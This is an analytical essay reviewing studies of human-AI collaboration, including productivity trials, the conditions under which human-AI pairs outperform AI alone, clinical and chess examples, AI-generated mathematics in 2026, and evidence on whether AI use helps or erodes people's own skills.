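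The balance may also change as models improve. A good customer-support agent could learn little from an AI assistant from 2020 or 2021, but today's strongest models can provide knowledge that many experts lack. If people gain most where the AI is better than they are, experts should gain more once it surpasses them. The original METR programmers went from a 19% slowdown to an estimated 18% speedup, which fits this prediction, but the problems with the second experiment make this weak support.

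### Faster work, better work and more kinds of work

With AI, a person can finish the same job sooner, do it better, or take on a job they would not otherwise have attempted. These gains do not always occur together. The best customer-support agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Consultants using GPT-4 improved on both speed and quality, except on a problem it could not solve.

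Speed can also be a poor guide to how much useful work people do. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how AI had changed their work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, but gain little because the chart hardly matters to the project.

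Even the lower figures may be too high, given how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged their own speed. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work it could examine, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

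Individual programmers can also produce more code without their company finishing more work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

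Suppose a piece of software takes a team 100 hours: 40 writing code, 20 reviewing it and 40 on everything else, such as meeting customers. If AI lets the team write code 30% faster, the writing takes about 31 hours. If the reviewers then need 25 hours because the code has more problems, the whole job takes 96 hours. The programmers are right that they write code much faster, but the company gets its software only about 4% sooner.

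Chen and Stratton did not assign companies to AI at random, so their result assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed similarly. But other company data suggest the same problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that, in records covering 22,000 developers, individual gains had continued by May 2026 while review times, bugs and failures had grown several times faster.

Anthropic may have carried more of the benefit through to its final product. METR studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the test scores. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate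 because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Many of the tasks also had clear right answers, so they may take less time to review than ordinary company software.

Experiments are worst at measuring new kinds of work. A biologist who cannot program might use AI to write software that analyses her data. She could not have done this before, so her gain cannot sensibly be measured as an increase in speed. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis left out tasks that either the person or the AI could not do alone, because it needed separate scores for each. Yet Engelbart counted solving previously insoluble problems as part of augmenting the intellect, and being able to write the software may be worth more to the biologist than any amount of time saved.

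## When do a person and an AI together beat the AI alone?

A person and an AI together beat the AI alone when the person corrects more mistakes than they add. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that the person might change to wrong ones. On average, the pairs that Vaccaro and colleagues studied did worse than the better partner working alone.

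### Rescued errors and spoiled answers

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the exact condition for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a doctor and an AI each decide whether a patient has a disease, and the doctor then gives the final answer. In every case, both are right, both are wrong, only the doctor is right, or only the AI is right. Assume also that when the two agree, the doctor keeps that answer.

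The final answer can then differ from the AI's only where they disagree. If only the doctor is right and she keeps to her own view, she rescues one of the AI's errors. If only the AI is right and she keeps to her own view, she spoils a right answer. In all other cases the final answer is the same as the AI's. So

pair's score = AI's score + errors rescued − right answers spoiled

and the pair beats the AI if the doctor rescues more than she spoils. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, this is enough for synergy, since a pair that beats the AI has also beaten the doctor. When the doctor is more accurate, the pair has to beat her instead, which it does if the AI's advice corrects more of her errors than it causes.

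The table pairs a doctor who is right in 800 of 1,000 cases with an AI that is right in 900, and then with one that is right in 990. It assumes that their errors are independent, meaning she is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. It also assumes that she keeps her own view in half of the cases where only she is right, and in a tenth of those where only the AI is right.

| | AI right in 900 | AI right in 990 |
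|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 792 |
| Only the doctor right | 80 | 8 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 198 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 2 |
| Errors rescued | 40 | 4 |
| Right answers spoiled | 18 | about 20 |
| Pair's score | 922 | about 974 |

The person adds 22 right answers to the weaker AI's score but removes about 16 from the stronger AI's. Her judgement is the same in both cases, but with the stronger AI she has only 8 errors to correct and 198 right answers that she could wrongly change.

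Whether she and the AI together beat the AI alone depends on how much more often she holds to her view when she is right than when she is wrong. In this example she does so five times as often (50% against 10%). If her errors and the AI's are independent, this ratio has to exceed the AI's odds of being right divided by hers. Her odds are 4 to 1. The weaker AI's odds are 9 to 1, so she needs a ratio above 2.25. The stronger AI's are 99 to 1, so she needs almost 25. If she still corrected half of the errors she could with the stronger AI, she would have to spoil fewer than 4 of the 198 right answers to improve on it.

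In practice, the doctor's errors and the AI's are often correlated. A blurred scan, for example, is hard for both to read, and the doctor cannot correct an error that she also makes.

### Seven clinical cases

Campagner and colleagues checked the condition against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and the other five used simulated ones. The last two columns of the table give the number of cases in which clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

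| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Errors rescued | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Signs of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
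| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

All seven pairs beat the clinicians alone, so every study found an augmentation gain. Only the last three found synergy, and in those three the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI, if only by a point for the X-rays. (Clinicians sometimes also changed an answer that the AI shared, which the simple condition leaves out. In the X-ray study they did this 26 times, and 16 of the changes were for the worse.)

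Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four studies a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from stepping in to correct its errors. But their own counts suggest that the clinicians' main problem was rejecting the AI's correct answers. When only the AI was right, the clinicians kept their wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time. When only the clinicians were right, they kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time, so there were few more AI errors they could have corrected. They would have scored higher by always deferring to the AI.

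The clinicians who beat the AI weren't always better at knowing when to keep their own answer, either. In the colitis study they kept it only 1.2 times as often when they were right as when they were wrong, a lower ratio than in three of the four failures. They beat the AI mainly because they started out ahead of it. The ratio was much higher in the X-ray study, at 4.7, but that study was small. The small-bowel result is close to a tie, with 350 answers spoiled and 336 rescued. None of the studies was designed to test the condition, so they can't show whether a stronger AI causes people to judge its answers badly or just leaves them fewer mistakes to correct.

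### Why confidence is a poor guide

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any rule for turning a person's and an AI's probabilities into a yes or a no can do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one. The result applies to the rule of following whoever is more confident when they disagree. The proof assumes that the person and the AI are both calibrated, which means that events to which they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.

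Suppose a doctor and a program assess the same 100 patients, with these results:

| Patients | Doctor | Program | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | ill, 80% sure | ill, 80% sure | ill |
| 15 | ill, 80% sure | healthy, 60% sure | healthy |
| 15 | healthy, 60% sure | ill, 80% sure | healthy |
| 10 | healthy, 60% sure | healthy, 60% sure | ill |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. Each is 80% sure about 75 patients and right about 60 of them, and 60% sure about the other 25 and right about 15, so each gets 75 of the 100 patients right. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so a hospital that goes with the more confident answer gets only 60 right. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 60.

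The doctor's 80% is an average over all the patients she feels that sure about, so it may be far off for the ones where the program disagrees with her. A hospital that kept a record of past disagreements would learn to follow the less confident of the two here, and would get 90 patients right.

The theorem leaves one safe exception, which is to overrule the AI when a calibrated person is completely certain, because such a person is then never wrong. A doctor could therefore leave every diagnosis to the AI except where she sees an obvious mistake. Any other rule, such as overruling the AI when she is 95% sure, needs more information, such as a record of who turned out to be right in past disagreements, or good reason to think the errors are independent. If the errors are independent, and illness and health are equally likely beforehand, the doctor should overrule the AI only when her confidence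 in her answer is higher than the AI's accuracy. She would need to be more than 90% sure to overrule the weaker AI in the earlier example, and more than 99% sure to overrule the stronger one.

A much weaker partner can still be useful if there is a record of disagreements. Suppose the AI makes ten errors in 1,000 patients, six of them among the 20 with metal implants. A doctor who is right only 80% of the time overall gets 18 of those 20 right. If the hospital gives her those patients and leaves the other 980 to the AI, the number of correct answers rises from 990 to 994. The benefit lasts until somebody trains the AI on more patients with implants.

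### How people use the advice

Doctors have not always benefited from access to a model that diagnoses better than they do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

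Goh's group had a better result in a 2025 trial with 92 doctors, which tested decisions about patients' care instead of diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. The trial therefore showed an augmentation gain but still no clear synergy.

Systems newer than GPT-4 have outperformed doctors by wider margins on some tests, though the comparisons are not always fair. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. No doctor worked with the system, so the test could not show whether a doctor would have improved the system's answers or made them worse.

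People can also follow an AI too readily. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions made it give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others.

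In the first of three experiments, people without the assistant got about 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Those who opened the chat followed more than 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this adoption of an AI's answers with hardly any scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

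Suppose that people reject a tenth of an AI's right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones, and that everyone who rejects a wrong answer then solves the puzzle. They would score higher than the AI alone if it were wrong on more than a third of the puzzles, and lower if it were wrong less often.

One later experiment added time pressure, and the other paid participants for right answers and gave them feedback. Most people still accepted wrong answers. Across all three experiments, participants accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers and overruled 19.7%, Kyle Orland reported in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. But they were solving puzzles for a study, and people may be more careful when a mistake would hurt them or someone else.

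Campagner and colleagues suggest making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This probably makes them less likely to copy the AI's mistakes. But all seven clinical studies already did this, and in four of them the clinicians stuck with too many of their own wrong answers. Committing first may simply lead people to trust themselves too much instead of trusting the AI too much. People need to know which cases the AI gets wrong, and they won't learn that by trusting it more or by trusting it less.

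### The rise and decline of human-computer chess teams

Chess offers a long record of how human-computer partnerships change as the computer improves. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. The computer was meant to calculate tactics while the human supplied strategy and long-term plans (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*).

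In June 2005 the website Playchess.com hosted a "freestyle" tournament for teams of people and computers, which Kasparov's 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* made famous. Teams of people with computers beat even the strongest machines playing alone, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398; grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. Kasparov attributed their win to how well they "coached" their machines to look deeply into the right positions.

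Cramton and Stephen knew how to use their chess programs, including where to direct their effort. They could not have corrected many of the programs' errors through superior chess skill. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), freestyle teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines between 2005 and 2008, although the programs were already stronger than any human. Tournaments are weak evidence for this, because teams brought different hardware and luck can decide the result of a few games. They do suggest that synergy can last for some years despite a gap in ability.

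As the programs improved, people had less to do. Kasparov later wrote that the human role had moved from strategy towards "quality control", as *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts. A 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, which Ciancarini and Pareschi discuss, compared results from ordinary, mixed and computer-only tournaments. Once strong programs were available, chess skill predicted success less well, and skill at choosing and configuring programs began to matter.

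Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that when choosing individual moves, a person working with a far stronger program can become an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve a move and many to ruin it. The doctor working with the AI that is right 990 times in 1,000 is in the same position. They add that the person may still contribute at another level, such as by choosing the objective or the tools. But there is little direct evidence on how much anyone adds to a modern chess program, since only seven of the 84 groups of recent chess studies they reviewed measured synergy.

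Shoresh tested the idea with simulated teams that paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, a much stronger program that learned by playing against itself. A further component decided whose move to play. Shoresh found a high potential for synergy, meaning that the weaker player's move was sometimes the better choice. But a team can exploit this only if someone recognises those positions, and in the simulation a machine did that as well.

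### Mathematics in late 2026

Humans now contribute very little to some mathematical work. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be met at once. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2 to the power *n* attempts, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could escape exponential growth. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of the new method on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input.

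Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A Lean proof confirms the result, so nobody had to correct it. The paper's host website labels it as mainly AI-generated text, of which humans understand "some parts".

In November, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gave a method for connecting a network as cheaply as possible, such as joining every house in a town with the least cable, that always finishes in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods either relied on random choices or took very slightly longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that finding such a method had been a huge open problem for decades and that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

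Khanna, Putterman and Song say that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra came up with all the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

A person can help the search without contributing any mathematics. In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which found a new lower bound related to the problem. Most of his messages were versions of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. The encouragement may have helped, but a program could send the same messages.

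Whether any of these cases counts as synergy depends on the goal. If the goal is a correct proof, Khanna, Putterman and Song may have added little to what the AI could have done alone, because a computer can check a proof in Lean. If the goal is for mathematicians to understand why the theorem is true, a clearer and simpler argument is a large part of the result. No one has compared their version with one that an AI simplified by itself, so we don't know whether theirs is better or only came first.

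Understanding is scarce. OpenAI released 372 results in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had worked towards for much of her career. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without an AI's help, so she asked an OpenAI model to piece together its scattered claims. Aaronson also quotes her as saying she could imagine a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, which AI would help check and carry out. But in the minimum spanning tree paper, the main ideas came from the AI.

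### Which contributions outlast a gap in ability?

A person's advantage over an AI at a skill may disappear, so a lasting contribution to the partnership has to come from something else. In 2023, researchers released GAIA, a set of questions that people find simple. People scored 92%, while GPT-4 with extra tools scored 15%. According to Margondai and colleagues, AI systems have since closed much of that gap.

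One such source is private information. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula may predict very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Researchers still call such exceptions "broken leg" cases. The person can improve on the formula by knowing a fact it doesn't include, even if their judgement is no better. This also fits the exception in Peng and colleagues' theorem, because knowing about a broken leg can justify near-certainty, unlike a general feeling of doubt.

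Suppose the AI that is right 990 times in 1,000 makes three of its ten errors because the patient told the doctor something that is not in the records. If she overrules the AI in only those three cases, the pair scores 993. She could get the same score by typing what the patient said into the system and letting it decide. Her information is valuable, but it doesn't give her a reason to make the decision herself, and a system that talks to patients directly could collect it without her. Knowledge that is hard to put into words should remain a human advantage for longer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists scientists' unspoken understanding of experiments among their remaining advantages, and the programmers in METR's first trial said that the AI lacked what they had learned over years on a project.

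The human role in choosing goals might seem more secure. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. King also thinks that scientists are still better than AI at spotting questions that are important as well as answerable.

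Spotting important questions is a skill, however, and machines may come to do it better than people, just as they came to choose better chess moves. A person's right to choose does not depend on skill. Suppose a family is planning a house, and an AI can design a better one than any architect. It may even predict correctly that they would be happier with a larger garden than with a larger kitchen. The family can still insist on the kitchen, because it is their house. Their choice does not spoil a right answer, since what they want is part of what makes an answer right. They would spoil it if they wanted a cheap house and insisted on an expensive kitchen by mistake. People are therefore still needed to settle what they want, even if a machine is better at working out how to get it.

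A person can also take responsibility for work without being better at it than the AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi used ChatGPT and Claude to help edit and organise their paper on chess, and they take full responsibility for the final version. If the paper contains an error, readers know who has to answer for it. Likewise, a patient can question a doctor who signs a diagnosis, and a court can hold the doctor liable.

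A doctor's signature does not make an AI's diagnosis more accurate, and checking the diagnosis takes time. Liability could even make the two together less accurate. A doctor who expects more blame for following the AI's mistake than for making her own has a reason to overrule it whenever she feels unsure, and if the AI is very accurate, she will mostly be replacing right answers with wrong ones. She can do more good with her responsibility before the system is in use, by refusing to adopt it until its makers have tested it on patients like hers.

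## Does using AI leave people more or less able on their own?

The effect depends mostly on whether people still do the thinking themselves. Students who use AI for explanations and hints tend to do as well or better afterwards without it, while those who have it supply answers tend to do no better, and sometimes worse. In randomised trials, students' ability without AI rises slightly on average. There is much less evidence about working professionals, and few experiments have followed anyone for more than a few months.

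### Why good work with AI does not show learning

Even without AI, doing well is different from learning. A student who crams the night before can pass an exam and forget the material within weeks. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) argue that much research on AI in education confuses the two. One meta-analysis of 69 studies reported that ChatGPT and similar tools had a large benefit for "student learning" (g = 0.7), but Yan and colleagues think the figure mostly reflects success on the task at hand. In another study they cite, undergraduates gave each other better feedback with AI's help, but the improvement shrank when they no longer had the AI.

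*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles with AI, then took the AI away and tested them again. People's scores with AI overestimated how well they did alone afterwards. Without AI, those who had earlier asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But people who ask for help may be worse at puzzles to begin with, so this comparison can't show that the help did harm.

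A convincing experiment assigns people at random to work with or without AI and later tests both groups without it. The group without AI shows how much people would have improved from practice alone. The test is more informative if it comes after a delay and uses new problems that people cannot answer from memory.

### Students who got the answers from AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which took place at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The classes differed only in what students could use while practising. Some had their notes and textbooks, some also had an ordinary chatbot based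 on GPT-4, and the rest had a GPT-4 chatbot set up as a tutor. The tutor was given the correct solutions and common mistakes, with instructions to offer hints without giving away the answer.

The table shows average marks out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65 | 32 |

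The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The tutoring chatbot more than doubled practice marks but made no detectable difference to exam marks. Higher practice marks were therefore not a reliable sign that students had learned more mathematics.

An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered that question correctly only 51% of the time, but its logical mistakes on a practice problem had little effect on how students did on the matching exam problem. The researchers concluded that these students did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch". Yet they did not think they had learned less, and students with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not.

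A short session with AI can have a similar effect on adults. In the second of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people practised fractions for about 15 minutes, some of them with GPT-5, and then tried three problems alone. The AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%. The gap was much larger in the first experiment, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had excluded people who failed the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had passed with the AI's help, so the second result is more trustworthy.

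Most of the loss in that second experiment was among people who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, and the test came straight afterwards, so some may have lost interest when the AI was removed rather than lost any skill.

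Programmers have shown the same pattern when learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers (InfoQ, 2026), to use a Python library they had never seen. Those with AI scored lower on a quiz about the library than those without, and were not significantly faster on average. Participants who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

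Some studies find no loss. In a university course on mathematical proofs, researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get early access to an AI support system and 78 to wait. The early group scored about 2.6 points higher on homework, but on a midterm without AI it averaged 70 and the other group 71.5, a difference that could easily be chance (*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026)). The experiment with the longest delay before a test did find a loss. In this 2025 study by Barcaui of 120 students, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in the traditional way (described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026)).

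Experiments like these cannot show what has happened to students in general since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied this using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve moving points on an interactive graph, which were much harder to give to one. If students had simply become lazier or the platform had changed, this should have affected both kinds of problem.

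Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. High-school students showed a similar drop, and ten-year-olds showed none. In supervised tests, the odds that college students would answer a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would take a student from 70% right to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because many students were using AI during the test.

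This is some of the best evidence that the losses extend beyond experiments. But the 25% comes from only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from 2% to 44%. The records also don't show who used AI, so they can't separate students who asked for answers from those who asked for explanations.

### Experienced doctors when the AI is off

Using AI may keep students from acquiring a skill, and it can also lead experts to lose skills they already have. The main evidence for the loss among experts is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Working without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared 795 examinations from the first period with 648 from the second. The 19 doctors had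 an average of nearly 28 years' experience. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others, and the study counted only examinations done without it.

Budzyń and colleagues did not assign any doctors to a group that never had the AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and perform nearly twice as many examinations. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers could not adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

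The figures from Budzyń and colleagues give some reason to suspect that the patients examined before and after AI was introduced were not comparable. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without it before. In randomised trials, this kind of software raises detection by about eight percentage points on average, so the rate with AI should have been about 36% if the patients were comparable and the doctors were as good as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerate the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse without AI. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would also lower the detection rates both with and without AI.

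The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter more for cancer, did not change. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have become less careful on days without the AI, which would still be bad for patients but easier to reverse. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy for deskilling. A much better test would have followed similar centres without AI over the same months.

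### What the brain recordings showed

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 MIT Media Lab study by Kosmyna and colleagues, attracted far more attention than its evidence deserved. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written.

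People's brains are, unsurprisingly, less active when a program writes their essay, but this doesn't show that they have become less able to write. A last session is more relevant to retained ability. In it, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and stayed less engaged. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants remained by then, and some of them were switching from no tool to ChatGPT. Those giving up ChatGPT were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the unaided group had already had three sessions of practice, so the difference may reflect less practice rather than lost ability.

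In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation of the original study's results. The memory finding is the most believable, since someone who doesn't compose a sentence has little reason to remember it. But the original study can't establish that ChatGPT harms the brain or causes a lasting loss of ability.

### Trials in which students learned more

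*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn even without special instructions. In the study, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT. On a test immediately afterwards without AI, those students got 63.5% right and the others 56.3%. A week later the ChatGPT group was still ahead, 54% to 50%, though this gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The ChatGPT group also wrote somewhat better essays without AI that week.

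One reason may be that the students with ChatGPT spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking things up. The time limit probably mattered too, because students had little else to do in the laboratory, so those with AI could not finish early and go home.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 randomised trials by other researchers that compared students with and without AI and then tested them unaided. On average, access to AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (margin of error 0.08 to 0.29). That would put the average student who had used AI ahead of about 58% of those who had not. The average is positive even with the Turkish trial included. Results varied from clear gains to none, and few trials retested students later.

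The largest of the 14 took place in Sierra Leone. Researchers working on LearnLM, Google's AI for education, randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms to continue as usual or to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons. Among the 1,423 students analysed, those in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test after eight weeks. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues studied 759 secondary-school students, some of whom practised English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance while the others did not. Those with the chatbot scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on an English test and 0.21 higher on the school's regular exam. The exam result is particularly useful because the researchers did not design the exam to match the chatbot's lessons.

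What such figures mean depends on the comparison group. Harvard students learned more than twice as much physics in less time from an AI tutor in their rooms as from their usual class, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. But they took the test at the end of each lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they would retain. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course for high-school students in Taipei, all of whom had an AI tutor that avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. For half the students, a program chose each problem based on how they were doing, while the others worked through a fixed list. Among the 770 students analysed, those with the personalised order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written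 exam without AI. This shows that giving students problems of the right difficulty helps, but since both groups had the AI tutor, it doesn't show that the tutor was better than no AI.

The results for programming are less encouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming students and found a gain of only 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Some of the studies let students use AI during the test, so this figure only partly reflects what students could do on their own.

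### What Go and chess professionals learned from stronger programs

In these trials the AI mostly taught what human teachers already knew. Board games show whether experts can learn from a machine that plays better than they do.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 and professionals began training with similar programs. The professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. Players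 don't have a program to consult in official games, so they had become better at playing on their own.

Like the colonoscopy study, this is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. But it covers 71 years, and a sudden improvement after such a long plateau is harder to attribute to a few unusual months. A more serious doubt is that the players may have memorised good openings from the programs, which would win games without making them much better at judging an unfamiliar position.

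Schut and colleagues tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity associated with choosing one plan over another. They kept only patterns that another program could learn from examples and that were missing from records of human games. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied what AlphaZero would have played, and solved new puzzles of the same type.

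All four players did better on the new puzzles than they had at first. With only four players and no control group, some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The study also did not test whether they won more games afterwards. Still, it suggests that people can learn something from a machine that no human had taught, even when they already know almost everything humans know about chess.

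### Effort, feedback and practice alone

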